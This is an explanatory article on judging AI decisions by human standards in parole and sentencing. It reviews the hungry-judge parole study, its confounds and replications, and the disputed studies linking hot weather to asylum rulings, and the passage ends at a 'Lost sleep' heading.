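# Human decisions as a standard for judging AI decisions

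## What it means to judge an AI decision by human decisions

People often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system's decisions by comparing them with human decisions. They ask whether a person would have decided the same way, or whether people do worse. A *human benchmark* is any use of human decisions as the standard for calling an AI decision good, acceptable or bad.

Criminal justice is a convenient place to study such benchmarks because courts record judges' decisions and some American courts already consult computer-generated risk scores. *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, including the performance and fairness of these tools and the strengths and biases of human judges. Researchers have since begun testing large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response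 to written input. A pilot study, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), compared the parole recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human judicial decisions in 150 cases. Such a comparison can establish different things depending on which human decisions serve as the standard, and there are several options.

### Four standards for one parole request

In an invented case, Tomas has served 30 months of a four-year sentence for burglary. He has been in prison once before, and his file contains a letter offering him a place on a rehabilitation programme. He asks for parole, which is release before the end of a sentence, usually under supervision. An AI system recommends release based on his file, but the judge refuses parole. Was the AI's recommendation good?

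Under the *actual-human standard*, the benchmark is what human decision-makers actually decide, including their errors. If a judge refused what the AI recommended, the recommendation was wrong. This standard is appealing because the court's records already contain the answers, but a ruling by a judge who misread the file counts as much as one by a judge who read it with care. People also call an AI system good enough if it does better than the judges it would replace. That claim needs some further measure of "better", because if matching the judges is the only measure, every departure from their rulings counts as an error and nothing can beat them.

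Suppose that 20 judges read Tomas's file separately and 14 of them would release him. Under the *pooled-human standard*, the benchmark is the average or majority of many human decisions on the same case, so the AI was right and the judge who refused was in the minority. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* uses such a benchmark. In it, 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, and the study measured three LLMs' accuracy against the judges' average sentence.

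Courts can rarely assign 20 judges to a file, so Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose to estimate how the 20 would decide. They would train a model on a court's past decisions and leave out facts such as the name of the assigned judge, the time of day and the weather, so that the prediction averages over them. If the model predicts release for files like Tomas's with a probability of 0.7, a refusal scores 0.7 on their "degree of error" and a release scores 0.3. The score estimates the share of judges who would disagree with the decision, and an appeal court would review the decisions with the highest scores first. The method relies on their blunt definition that "a decision is made in error if most judges would think it is". Laqueur and Copus concede that there might still be a good argument for a decision that every judge thinks is mistaken.

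Suppose next that the letter from the rehabilitation programme is eleven months old. A careful judge would notice the date, call the programme and postpone the decision for a week. None of the 20 judges did this. Under the *ideal-human standard*, the benchmark is what a reasonable, careful or conscientious person would do, whether or not most people do it. By this standard, the AI's recommendation was premature, and so were all 20 judges' answers. But there is no record of the ideal judge's decisions, so someone has to work out what she would do and defend the answer against people who disagree.

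The *outcome standard* judges an AI decision by what happens afterward (for example, whether a released prisoner returns to prison), regardless of what humans decided. It can't score the AI's recommendation in Tomas's case, because the judge refused to release him and nobody will learn what he would have done outside. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that data record an outcome only for the option someone chose. Even if the judge had released him, that one result would have been weak evidence of whether the recommendation was good. If one in ten men with Tomas's record is arrested again, releasing all of them may be sound, even though one release in ten will look like a mistake.

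The outcome standard becomes more informative over many cases, but it has other problems. Laqueur and Copus observe that researchers count arrests or convictions because they cannot count crimes, so people from heavily policed areas will look more dangerous than they are. In most areas of law there is no obvious outcome to count; for example, no later event shows whether a workplace was a hostile environment.

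The same recommendation about one prisoner can be judged wrong, right, premature or impossible to score, depending on the standard. Much argument about whether an AI system is "as good as a human" mixes up these standards. Suppose a vendor reports 90% agreement with past rulings and a critic replies that those rulings were unfair. Both may be correct, because the vendor is using the actual-human standard and the critic is using the ideal-human one.

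### Verdicts and the reasons behind them

Suppose an AI system agrees with the judges on a thousand files like Tomas's. It then has *human-likeness of outcome*, meaning that it reaches the verdicts humans reach. But it may reach them in a different way. Perhaps, in the files it learned from, prisoners with strong cases tended to have lawyers who wrote long letters, and the system learned to rely on the length of the letter. Judges don't decide by letter length, so the system would stop agreeing with them if lawyers changed how much they wrote.

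*Human-likeness of process* means the system reaches its decisions by weighing the considerations humans weigh, in the way they weigh them. Such a system can still disagree with the judge in a particular case. It might give Tomas's earlier prison term and his rehabilitation place the same weight as the judge does, but recommend release where the judge refused it because of a misread date.

The difference matters in practice because the techniques that copy verdicts best may not try to copy reasons. An older method, judgmental bootstrapping, fits a simple statistical formula to an expert's past decisions to infer the rules the expert uses. Laqueur and Copus recommend machine learning instead, and say it aims only to produce results that look as if the model had discovered the rules. That is enough for their purpose, which is to flag odd decisions for human review, but it would be a weaker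 basis for letting the model decide.

An LLM can also print an explanation with its moral verdict, but nothing in its design guarantees that the process producing the verdict has the same structure as the reasoning in the explanation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses this, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem". A well-written paragraph about Tomas's prospects is therefore weak evidence that those prospects influenced the verdict. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues try to get closer to the process by also testing whether a model picks out the morally relevant features of a situation, how it weights them, and whether it recognises that information is missing. In Tomas's case, that last ability would separate a system that questions the old letter from one that happens to give the popular answer.

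Agreement with humans also does not guarantee accuracy. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave three LLMs, including GPT-4o, descriptions of 1,000 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. They compared the answers with the majority vote of lay people who had judged the same defendants, with COMPAS (a commercial risk score that American courts use), and with later arrest records. The LLMs' answers were much closer to the lay people's than to the COMPAS predictions, but no more accurate than either. The models are now two years old and newer ones may predict better, but a newer model's agreement with people still would not show that its predictions are right.

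### Extraneous factors and how to test for them

The judge refused Tomas at ten to one, shortly before lunch. If the time of day made the difference, the decision went wrong because of an *extraneous factor*, which is something that changes a decision even though the rules governing that decision give no reason to change it. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) made the idea famous. It reported that Israeli parole judges ruled more favourably just after food breaks.

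Both halves of the definition are needed. If the hour has no effect on the ruling, it is merely irrelevant. And the rules, which differ from place to place, settle what counts as a reason. Tomas's poor health would be an extraneous factor under rules that ignore health and a legitimate one under rules that allow release on compassionate grounds. In symbols, let *r* stand for every feature of the case that the rules treat as a reason, and let *x* stand for something else, such as the hour. Then *x* is an extraneous factor if

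P(release | *r*, *x*) ≠ P(release | *r*, *x′*)

for some change from *x* to *x′*, that is, if the chance of release moves when *x* changes and *r* stays put.

To test whether an extraneous factor affects a decision, a researcher can change the factor, hold every legitimate reason fixed, and see whether the decision changes. With an AI system this can be done almost literally, by submitting Tomas's file many times and altering only the hour stamped on it. Mallari and colleagues ran a test of this type when they attached photographs to the defendants' descriptions. The faces came from a research database and belonged to other people, so they gave no reason to predict anything, yet they made the models' predictions more accurate. The researchers doubt that the models drew anything useful from the faces, and suspect that the presence of any image shifts a model into a different way of answering.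 A factor can therefore improve the results and still be extraneous, because it gives no reason for the decision.

A human judge is harder to test, because nobody can have her hear Tomas at ten to one, wipe her memory and have her hear him again at two. Researchers have to compare different prisoners heard at different times, so the legitimate reasons for the decisions are not automatically the same. Suppose the van from the low-security wing reaches the court first, so that 80% of the morning's prisoners come from that wing and only 20% of the afternoon's do. Suppose also that the judge releases 70% of low-security prisoners and 20% of the others, whatever the time. She then releases 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of prisoners in the morning and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% in the afternoon. The release rate halves even though the time of day has no influence on her decisions.

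The van timetable is a *confound*, a hidden third factor that makes one thing look like the cause of another by producing a correlation between them. A researcher who knows about the wings can compare low-security prisoners only with each other, and the apparent effect of the hour disappears. But this works only for factors that someone recorded, and even then it may fall short. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that statistical control may not remove all of a variable's influence if the variable is recorded in rough categories or with error. For example, "low-security" may cover both model prisoners and men who are only waiting for a transfer.

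Random variation deals with confounds that nobody thought of. If a lottery sets the order of hearings, strong and weak cases will be spread roughly evenly over the day, and so will features that no file mentions. Any large difference that remains between hours must then come from the hour or from something that goes with it, such as hunger. Courts seldom hold lotteries, so the next best thing is variation that nobody planned with the cases in mind. For example, clerks don't schedule parole hearings around football results, so if a judge grants fewer requests after her team loses, that is fairly clean evidence that the loss affected her decisions. Differences between hearings within a day are much weaker evidence, because clerks, lawyers and prison staff may all influence the order.

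### Noise and shared bias

If the outcome of Tomas's case depends on which of the 20 judges he gets, the system has *noise*, unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. In a doctoral thesis that used machine learning to analyse parole hearings, Hong found that commissioners differ widely in how punitive they are and that which commissioner is assigned significantly influences the result. In the study with the retired judges, the LLMs' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. But low noise doesn't make sentences right, since a system that gave every burglar the same absurd sentence would also have no noise.

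Averaging judges' decisions reduces noise, because one judge's harshness offsets another's leniency. It does not reduce *shared bias*, an error that most decision-makers make in the same direction. For example, a parole judge may read in the newspaper that a prisoner she released has committed a crime, but she never learns that a prisoner she refused would not have committed one. Because every judge gets the same one-sided feedback, all of them may come to refuse parole too often.

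In a separate study of parole in New York, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. This is some evidence that the board leaned towards refusal, but it isn't proof, since a board may also refuse people because their crimes were serious, and the arrest rate doesn't measure how serious those crimes were.

Pooling judges' decisions can make errors more likely if the judges share a bias. The case for pooling rests on Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. If 11 judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If a bias lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Laqueur and Copus themselves say that more votes give better decisions as long as the judges are,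 on average, making good ones.

### Where the standard comes from

That condition is hard to check, because doing so requires an idea of a good decision that does not simply repeat what the judges decided. Yet people's idea of a good parole decision comes from human decisions. Legislators chose the criteria, judges worked out case by case what the criteria meant, and appeal courts reversed the rulings they found indefensible. The record of these decisions also includes mistakes but does not identify them, so an AI system that learns from the record learns from the mistakes as well as the good decisions.

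A record of human decisions can easily come to be treated as a standard for AI decisions. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as the young or the elderly, or people of higher or lower social status. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that one of the experiment's authors described its original purpose as purely descriptive, but that researchers went on to suggest that the pooled answers could be used to automate such decisions. If most respondents had favoured saving the rich, a car that followed the pooled answers would favour them too.

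People can correct some of their decisions by checking them against rules they would defend on reflection. The judge who refused Tomas at ten to one, just before lunch, would presumably agree that the time of day is no reason to refuse anybody, so by her own rule it was wrong to refuse him for that reason. This check works well for the effect of lunch, but much less well for the fear of a newspaper story, which most judges might sincerely describe as caution.

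## The Israeli parole study and its confounds

Legal scholars have long argued about what decides a case. *Formalism* holds that judges apply legal rules to the facts. *Realism* holds that other influences also matter, such as a judge's politics or state of mind, and is often caricatured as the view that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. Danziger and colleagues tested the caricature on parole rulings. By July 2026 their paper had 1,012 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and advocates of AI in courts use its result as an argument. The strength of this evidence depends on whether rulings changed during the day because the judges' state of mind changed or because the cases differed.

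### Three sessions a day

The researchers collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average. They presided over two parole boards, which together handled about 40% of the parole requests in Israel. On each board, a criminologist and a social worker advised the judge. About 78% of the rulings were on parole itself, and the rest were on smaller requests, such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison.

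A judge ruled on about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Danziger and colleagues calculated the share of favourable rulings at each position within a session. At the start of a session, judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and went back to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled favourably more often at the start of a session than at the end.

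The researchers counted a ruling as unfavourable if the judge postponed the case, because a delay keeps the prisoner where he is. But a judge who postpones a case has not decided that the prisoner should stay in prison. Postponements made up 48% of the unfavourable rulings, and without them the overall share of favourable rulings would be about 52% instead of 36%.

The fall to nearly zero also depends on a small number of cases. Few sessions were long, so the late positions contain few rulings, and the published graph already leaves out the last 5% of rulings in each session. In their supporting information, the researchers report a drop of about 45 points instead of 65 when only the first 80% of cases in each session are included.

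The difference between early and late cases is also large among similar prisoners, though smaller than the headline difference. Among men who had a place on a rehabilitation programme and had never been in prison before, judges ruled favourably on 52% to 63% of those in the first three positions of a session and 9% to 27% of those in the last three, depending on how many months they had served. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 members.

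The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded factors fixed. They held fixed the judge, the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, the rehabilitation plan, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. Cases at the start of a session still did better. The severity of the crime and the months served had no consistent effect on the rulings. Earlier prison terms and the rehabilitation plan did, but over 98% of prisoners had a plan. This is a little worrying for the study because it suggests the judges were responding to things the researchers had not recorded, such as what the prisoner's lawyer said, and the regression couldn't hold those fixed.

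### Fatigue and the order of cases

Danziger and colleagues suggest that the judges became mentally tired. On this account, making repeated decisions uses up a person's mental resources, and a tired person tends to choose whatever leaves things as they are. They cite a study in which German car buyers accepted the manufacturer's default option more often late in a long series of choices. For a parole judge, the default is to keep the prisoner in prison.

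"Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" offers some evidence that refusing is the easier decision. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and had written verdicts of about 90 words, while unfavourable ones took 5.21 minutes and had verdicts of about 47 words. However, a refusal might be short because the request was hopeless, whether or not the judge was tired.

The researchers also put both the number of cases the judge had decided in the session and the number of minutes that had passed into their regression. Only the number of cases mattered, which hints that judges tire from deciding cases rather than from the passing of time. But the two numbers rise together, so the data can't separate their effects well. Nobody measured the judges' tiredness, hunger or mood, and every break brought both food and rest. Danziger and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the food or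 the rest made the difference, although the popular name "hungry judge effect" implies that hunger was the cause.

The fatigue explanation also depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merit. Otherwise the order is a confound, like the van timetable in the earlier example.

Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking that the order of cases was unrelated to merit. With rare exceptions, they say, a case's position depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings, and they left through a different door, so they couldn't learn when the judge had eaten or how many cases had gone before. The judge chose when to take a break, but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared.

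The researchers also asked 23 lawyers what influences a parole decision, and none mentioned the order of cases. Of 16 parole board members, 15 thought the order had no relation to the rulings, and the other thought a prisoner's chances improved as a session went on. Finally, the researchers calculated 20 correlations between a case's position and the severity of the crime, the time served and earlier prison terms. Four were statistically significant, but they were small and differed in direction. The crimes in the first three positions were slightly more serious than those in the last three, which should have made early rulings harsher.

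The surveys are good evidence that nobody was exploiting the order of cases, but weaker evidence that the order was unrelated to merit, because the two can be related without anyone intending it. For example, if a case's position depends on when the lawyer arrives, it matters where prisoners without a lawyer fall in the order.

### Prisoners without lawyers

In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, a letter to the journal that had published the study, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) concluded that the order of cases was not random. They examined the original data and 227 more decisions from 12 additional hearing days, and interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and other participants. Boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually go last, and they are less likely to get parole.

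Together, these two practices could produce both halves of the pattern. The share of favourable rulings would fall during a session because the prisoners with lawyers go first. It would rise after the break because the board starts on another prison, whose prisoners with lawyers again go first. The meal itself would have no effect on the rulings and would only coincide with the change from one prison to the next.

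Suppose that 35% of prisoners with a lawyer succeed and 15% of those without one, and that the sorting is perfect, so every session opens with prisoners who have lawyers and closes with prisoners who don't. The success rate would then fall from 35% to 15% during each session and return to 35% after the break. This curve has the same shape as the published graph, but its 20-point drop is less than a third as large. With numbers like these, lawyers could explain only part of the result.

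Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they repeated their analysis controlling for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. This answers the claim that lawyers explain the whole trend. But Glöckner points out that they did not report whether the trend was still as large, and he doubts that it was. He has a point, since the objection was mostly about the trend's size, and a trend can remain after a control but be half as large.

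### Too large for tiredness

The size of the drop is itself a reason for doubt. Glöckner takes it as a fall from 65% to 5%. To compare it with the effects that psychologists find in laboratory experiments on mental depletion, he needs to put both on the same scale.

The odds of a favourable ruling are 65/35, or about 1.86, at the start of a session and 5/95, or about 0.053, at the end. The first number is about 35 times the second. Psychologists usually report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). A standard formula converts a ratio of odds into *d*:

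*d* = ln(35) × √3/π ≈ 3.56 × 0.55 ≈ 1.96

By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.8 large. Glöckner cites a review that combined many depletion experiments, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. In a later replication, 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

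By the same formula, a depletion effect of 0.25, the top of the review's range, would lower the share of favourable rulings from 65% to about 54% during a session. An effect of 0.04 would lower it to about 63%. The psychologist Daniel Lakens also argued in 2017 that the reported drop is too large for a psychological mechanism to have caused it.

This is a strong argument against the claim that tiredness moved the rulings by 60 points. It is weaker against a smaller effect because, as Glöckner acknowledges, a morning of parole hearings may tire people more than an experiment does. It also doesn't identify a mechanism other than tiredness that could produce such a large drop.

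### A judge who never tires

Favorable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavorable ones took 5.21, and Glöckner found a confound in this difference. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits, never gets tired, and has about an hour for each session. If she can see that the next case won't fit into the remaining time, she takes her break and hears that case first when she comes back.

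Suppose every grant takes exactly 7.37 minutes and every refusal exactly 5.21. When six minutes remain before the break, there is time for a refusal but not a grant. The judge hears the next case before the break if it deserves a refusal and after the break if it deserves a grant. As a result, sessions tend to end with refusals and the next ones to begin with grants.

The same difference affects how many cases a session contains. Eight grants fill 59 minutes of the hour, while eleven refusals fill only 57. The judge can reach an eleventh case only if at most one of the eleven is a grant, because two would take the total past 61 minutes. So even if 36% of all prisoners deserve parole, the success rate in the eleventh position can't be higher than about 9%. The rate is low because a session reaches an eleventh case only when almost everybody in it has a weak case, not because the prisoners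 in that position have worse luck.

Real cases vary in length, so Glöckner generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, and let the times vary around the two averages. Let *F*g(*t*) be the share of grants that take less than *t* minutes and *F*r(*t*) the share of refusals that do. When *t* minutes remain, the share of grants among the cases that still fit is

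0.36 × *F*g(*t*) / (0.36 × *F*g(*t*) + 0.64 × *F*r(*t*))

With his averages and a standard deviation of two minutes, the formula gives these results:

| Minutes left | Grants that fit | Refusals that fit | Share of grants among cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 6 | 25% | 65% | 18% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

In the simulation, the tireless judge granted about 45% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The curve looked much like the one from the real courts.

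Glöckner assumed that case lengths had a standard deviation of two minutes, which makes his effect larger. The real figure was about five minutes, but using it would have produced many cases with negative lengths. He also tried a skewed distribution that is closer to real decision times, and he reports similar conclusions from both. But with the skewed times, the formula above gives a share of 28% when five minutes remain, compared with 13% in the table. The artefact has the same direction under both distributions, but its size depends on how the times vary.

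A more serious doubt is whether a judge could know how long the next case would take. According to Danziger and colleagues, she learned nothing about the next case in advance. Glöckner answers that she needs only a rough idea, which she might get from the thickness of the file, the kind of request, the presence of a lawyer or the behaviour of the staff. This is plausible, but he has no evidence that the judges used such clues.

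The artefact disappears if the judge can't tell how long a case will take before she starts it. Suppose she keeps starting new cases until the hour is over. She starts an eleventh case whenever the first ten took less than an hour. That decision doesn't depend on anything about the eleventh case, so its chance of success is 36%, like that of any other case. Glöckner's simulation without foresight confirmed this.

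Glöckner then removed the last 5% of the rulings in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had sensibly done for their graph to avoid positions with very few cases. But when a judge stops after going over time, her last case is usually a long one, and long cases are more often grants. Removing the last rulings therefore removes more grants than refusals. When he also assumed a slight tendency for each ruling to resemble the one before it, a judge without any foresight produced a drop of about 15 points.

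He concludes that time management could account for a drop of between 15 and 45 points, but he acknowledges that it leaves some of the pattern unexplained. The real judges ruled favourably in about 65% of cases at the start of a session, but his simulated judge did so in only 45%. The high rate in the first session of the day is especially hard to explain, since a judge is unlikely to postpone a case to another day and another panel. He couldn't test his explanation on the real rulings, because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues the data did not allow them to share it. The simulation therefore shows that the published curve does not prove the judges were tired. More data from the courts is needed to tell whether the judges planned their sessions this way.

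### New rulings from the same courts

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful evidence on the dispute because it uses newly collected rulings to test the main objections directly. It is not an independent replication, since two of its four authors, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, also co-wrote the 2011 study. It is also a discussion paper, a format that its publisher describes as often preliminary.

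They gathered 2,360 cases by hand from the files of Israeli parole judges in 2005, 2006 and 2008. They removed cases the judge had postponed, cases the lawyer and the prosecutor had settled in advance, requests that did not concern new parole applications, and some others, which left 804 rulings on 82 days. They did not cut off the ends of the sessions, so Glöckner's criticism of the missing 5% does not apply.

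The share of favourable rulings fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% at the end. This is half the original drop, and even this figure compares the two extremes of the curve. Elsewhere in the same paper, the authors put an early prisoner's advantage at up to 20 points. On average, each later position lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 2.13 points in the raw data and by 1.38 points after controlling for the recorded factors. At 1.38 points per position, a prisoner would have to move back 22 places to lose 30 points, but the average case was sixth in its session.

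The new data confirm that legal representation was one of the confounds. About 42% of the prisoners had a lawyer, and 73% of those got parole, compared with 46% of the others. The share of prisoners with a lawyer fell by about three points with each later position. Meier and colleagues estimate that having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole among prisoners who were otherwise similar on paper. Multiplying three points by 0.18 suggests that lawyers account for about half a point of the raw slope of 2.13 points per position, or a quarter of it.

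The rest of the slope remained when Meier and colleagues analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.25 points for prisoners without a lawyer and by 1.65 points for those with one. Separating the groups is a better test than adding a control to a regression, because having a lawyer can't explain differences among prisoners who all lacked one. The slope also barely changed when the researchers controlled for which prison each prisoner came from, which suggests that the grouping by prison didn't produce it.

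They then looked for signs of the time management Glöckner described. If judges postponed long cases until after a break, early cases should take longer than late ones, but the length of a case hardly changed with its position. The researchers also compared early and late cases within the same session. In the simulation, the late positions come mostly from sessions full of weak cases, and a comparison within one session removes that difference. The slope was 1.65 points per position, no smaller than before, although the estimate was less precise.

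Other tests gave Meier and colleagues weaker support. According to Glöckner's simulations, the slope should be close to zero if one drops the first few or the last few cases in each session. When Meier and colleagues dropped the first three, it was 0.94 points per position, and when they dropped the last three, it was 0.90. They rightly stress that these numbers are still large and negative, but they are also about a third smaller than 1.38, and the estimate without the first three cases is only marginally significant. Time management may have contributed to the trend at the edges of the sessions, but it does not look like the main cause.

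Late prisoners may still have had weaker cases in some way that the files do not record. The two papers give different accounts of how the order was set. According to the 2011 paper, a prisoner's place depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. According to the 2025 paper, officials said that the Israel Prison Service set the order randomly, and late vans sometimes changed it. A random order would not put prisoners with lawyers early, so something other than chance affected the order at least a little.

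The authors checked 12 characteristics of the cases and found that only the presence of a lawyer clearly varied with position. They also estimated that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the effect on rulings. This estimate is reassuring to the extent that the recorded factors are a good guide to the unrecorded ones. The recorded factors include the prisoner's behaviour in prison, which the 2011 regressions left out, but not other charges pending against the prisoner, the experts' opinions of him, or anything that happened at the hearing.

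### Who goes back to prison

Meier and colleagues collected the new rulings to answer another question, whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison. In their data, 37% of the prisoners whom judges released early were back in prison by 2013, compared with 50% of those who served their full term. This difference doesn't show that early release keeps people out of prison, because judges try to release the prisoners least likely to commit another crime.

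The order of cases offers a way around this. If a prisoner's position in the session is random, early and late prisoners are alike on average, and the only relevant difference between them is that judges released more of the early ones. Suppose one group of 100 prisoners appears ten positions later than another. On the paper's estimates, judges will release about 14 fewer people from the later group, and about 9 more people from that group will return to prison. If the additional denials are the only cause of the extra returns, each denial causes an average of 9/14, or about 0.64, extra returns. Economists call this method *instrumental variables*, with position in the queue as the instrument.

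This would be an important result for the outcome standard. The standard can't score a single refusal, but comparing groups can estimate the average effect of the refusals that depended on position. If Meier and colleagues are right, those refusals made the public less safe in the years that followed. They conclude that a judge who is close to undecided should release the prisoner.

The size of the estimate is hard to believe, however. A reduction of 64 points is possible only if at least 64% of borderline prisoners would have returned to prison after a refusal, and the figure among all prisoners who served their full term was 50%. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points to 115, and no probability can fall by 115 points. The true effect may be near the lower end, close to the paper's ordinary regression estimate of 12 points.

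Another possible explanation is that prisoners heard later were, on average, more likely to commit another crime, for reasons the judge could see and the researchers could not. This would produce the same data even if the judge was never tired and early release had no effect, because she would refuse more of these prisoners and more of them would return to prison. So the finding about returns to prison can't support the claim that the order was arbitrary, because it depends on that claim. The researchers tried to allow for this by supposing that up to a third of the link between position and returning to prison had some other cause. Early release still seemed to reduce returns, but the hidden difference could be larger than they allowed for.

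### How large an effect is left

The drop from 65% to nearly zero overstates how much a judge's state of mind affects her rulings. In the original analysis, the drop shrinks to 45 points when the last fifth of each session is excluded, and some of that is due to lawyers and possibly to the planning of sessions. The 2025 data give a better basis for an estimate. Sessions had about ten cases, and the chance of parole fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points with each position, so a prisoner in tenth place had a chance about 8 to 12 points lower than an equivalent prisoner in first.

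Meier and colleagues also estimate that being among the first three cases in a session raised the chance of parole by 12 points, to about 65%, compared with 53% for the other cases. On Glöckner's scale this is a *d* of about 0.28, slightly above the top of the range that he cites for laboratory experiments, so the objection that the effect is impossibly large is weak against this smaller estimate. The true effect could still be lower, or even zero, if late cases were weaker in ways that nobody recorded.

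The cause of the effect is less certain than its size. Neither study measured hunger or fatigue. Meier and colleagues report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta reanalysed the 2011 data and found the same main patterns, but also found that a judge was more likely to grant parole if she had just granted it to the previous prisoner. Meier and colleagues found this in their own data too. It fits poorly with the fatigue explanation, in which granting parole takes more effort and so should make the judge more likely to refuse the next request. It would be less surprising if strong cases tended to arrive in runs, for example because one lawyer had several clients. Daljord and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test other explanations, such as hunger or anger.

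For a prisoner like Tomas, whom the judge refused at 12:50, the evidence supports only a modest suspicion that the timing affected the ruling. Out of 100 prisoners with the same file, perhaps ten would get a different ruling in the last place before lunch than in the first place after it. Whether a prisoner had a lawyer made a larger difference in the 2025 data, about 18 percentage points. Israeli parole law doesn't list having a lawyer among the factors a judge must consider, but a lawyer can draw the judge's attention to factors it does list, such as a good rehabilitation plan. Part of that difference, unlike any effect of the hour, may therefore reflect legitimate reasons for release.

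## Other findings on extraneous factors in judges' decisions

Writers who want courts to use algorithms also cite findings other than the parole study. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who responded to worries about biased algorithms by saying that judges' decisions depend on whether they are hungry and whether their local football team won at the weekend. Other researchers have linked rulings to hot weather, lost sleep, religious fasting and rolls of the dice. If sound, these findings would make a case against human judges that barely needs the parole study, but at least two of them, on heat and sleep, held up poorly when others checked them.

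### Hot days and asylum

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, matched about 207,000 asylum cases from American immigration courts between 2000 and 2004 to that day's outdoor temperature in the court's city. They used regression to control for the judge, the applicant's nationality, the season in each city, air pollution and other weather conditions. On days that were 10°F warmer, judges were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to grant asylum, a drop of 6.55% relative to the average rate. The hearings took place in climate-controlled buildings, so the researchers suggested that heat had changed the judges' mood or appetite for risk.

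The design looks strong because the weather doesn't depend on the merits of an asylum case. Heyes and Saberian also ran placebo tests, replacing the day's temperature with the temperature one day or 100 days earlier or later. The effect almost disappeared, as it should if the heat on the day was the cause.

However, Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the data. Heyes and Saberian had used the weather in Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia, and had averaged temperatures over the wrong hours because they mistook Greenwich time for local time. They had also dropped every case from 2001 because one pollution measure was missing, and had counted withdrawn or abandoned applications, which made up 27% of the cases, as refusals.

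With these errors corrected, the effect shrank to about 0.4 points, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate) of about the same size. Spamann then extended the data to 1990–2019, about 607,000 rulings, and found that judges were 0.3 points *more* likely to grant asylum when the day was 10°F warmer. This estimate was small and, by his most cautious calculation, consistent with zero, so he did not conclude that heat makes judges generous. He also examined about 472,000 sentences by federal judges and found no effect of temperature on whether they sent offenders to prison or for how long.

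In *Correction to Temperature and Decisions* (2022), Heyes and Saberian accepted several of the corrections and acknowledged Spamann's finding for the longer period, but maintained that the effect was real in 2000–2004. When they left out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, the estimate returned to almost 1 point. Many of these applicants had applied under a special rule for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion. Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided these cases by different criteria and on clearer facts, which presumably left less room for a judge's mood.

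Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute in the form of a judicial opinion and sided with Spamann. He pointed out that judges differed as widely on Chinese applicants as on others, so they evidently had discretion. If mood couldn't affect Chinese cases, heat should have made no difference to them either. But when Roodman applied Heyes and Saberian's revised method to those cases alone, heat appeared to make judges much more generous. It's hard to see why heat would push the same judges in opposite directions depending on the applicant's nationality.

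Heyes and Saberian also studied parole hearings in California from 2012 to 2015. In their corrected analysis, a 10°F rise in temperature lowered the chance of parole by about 3.6 percentage points. Roodman applied the same method to the next four years of hearings and got 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

Roodman also describes studies from other places, with conflicting results. Evans and Siminski found essentially no effect of heat on criminal cases in New South Wales, while Behrer and Bolotnyy found that judges in Texas dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences on days above 90°F. Heat was associated with more convictions in India, but Craigie et al., in *Temperature and Convictions*, could not tell whether it affected the judges or the witnesses, defendants and prosecutors. So heat may affect trials in some places, but there is little reason to think it changes rulings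 by making judges irritable.

### Lost sleep

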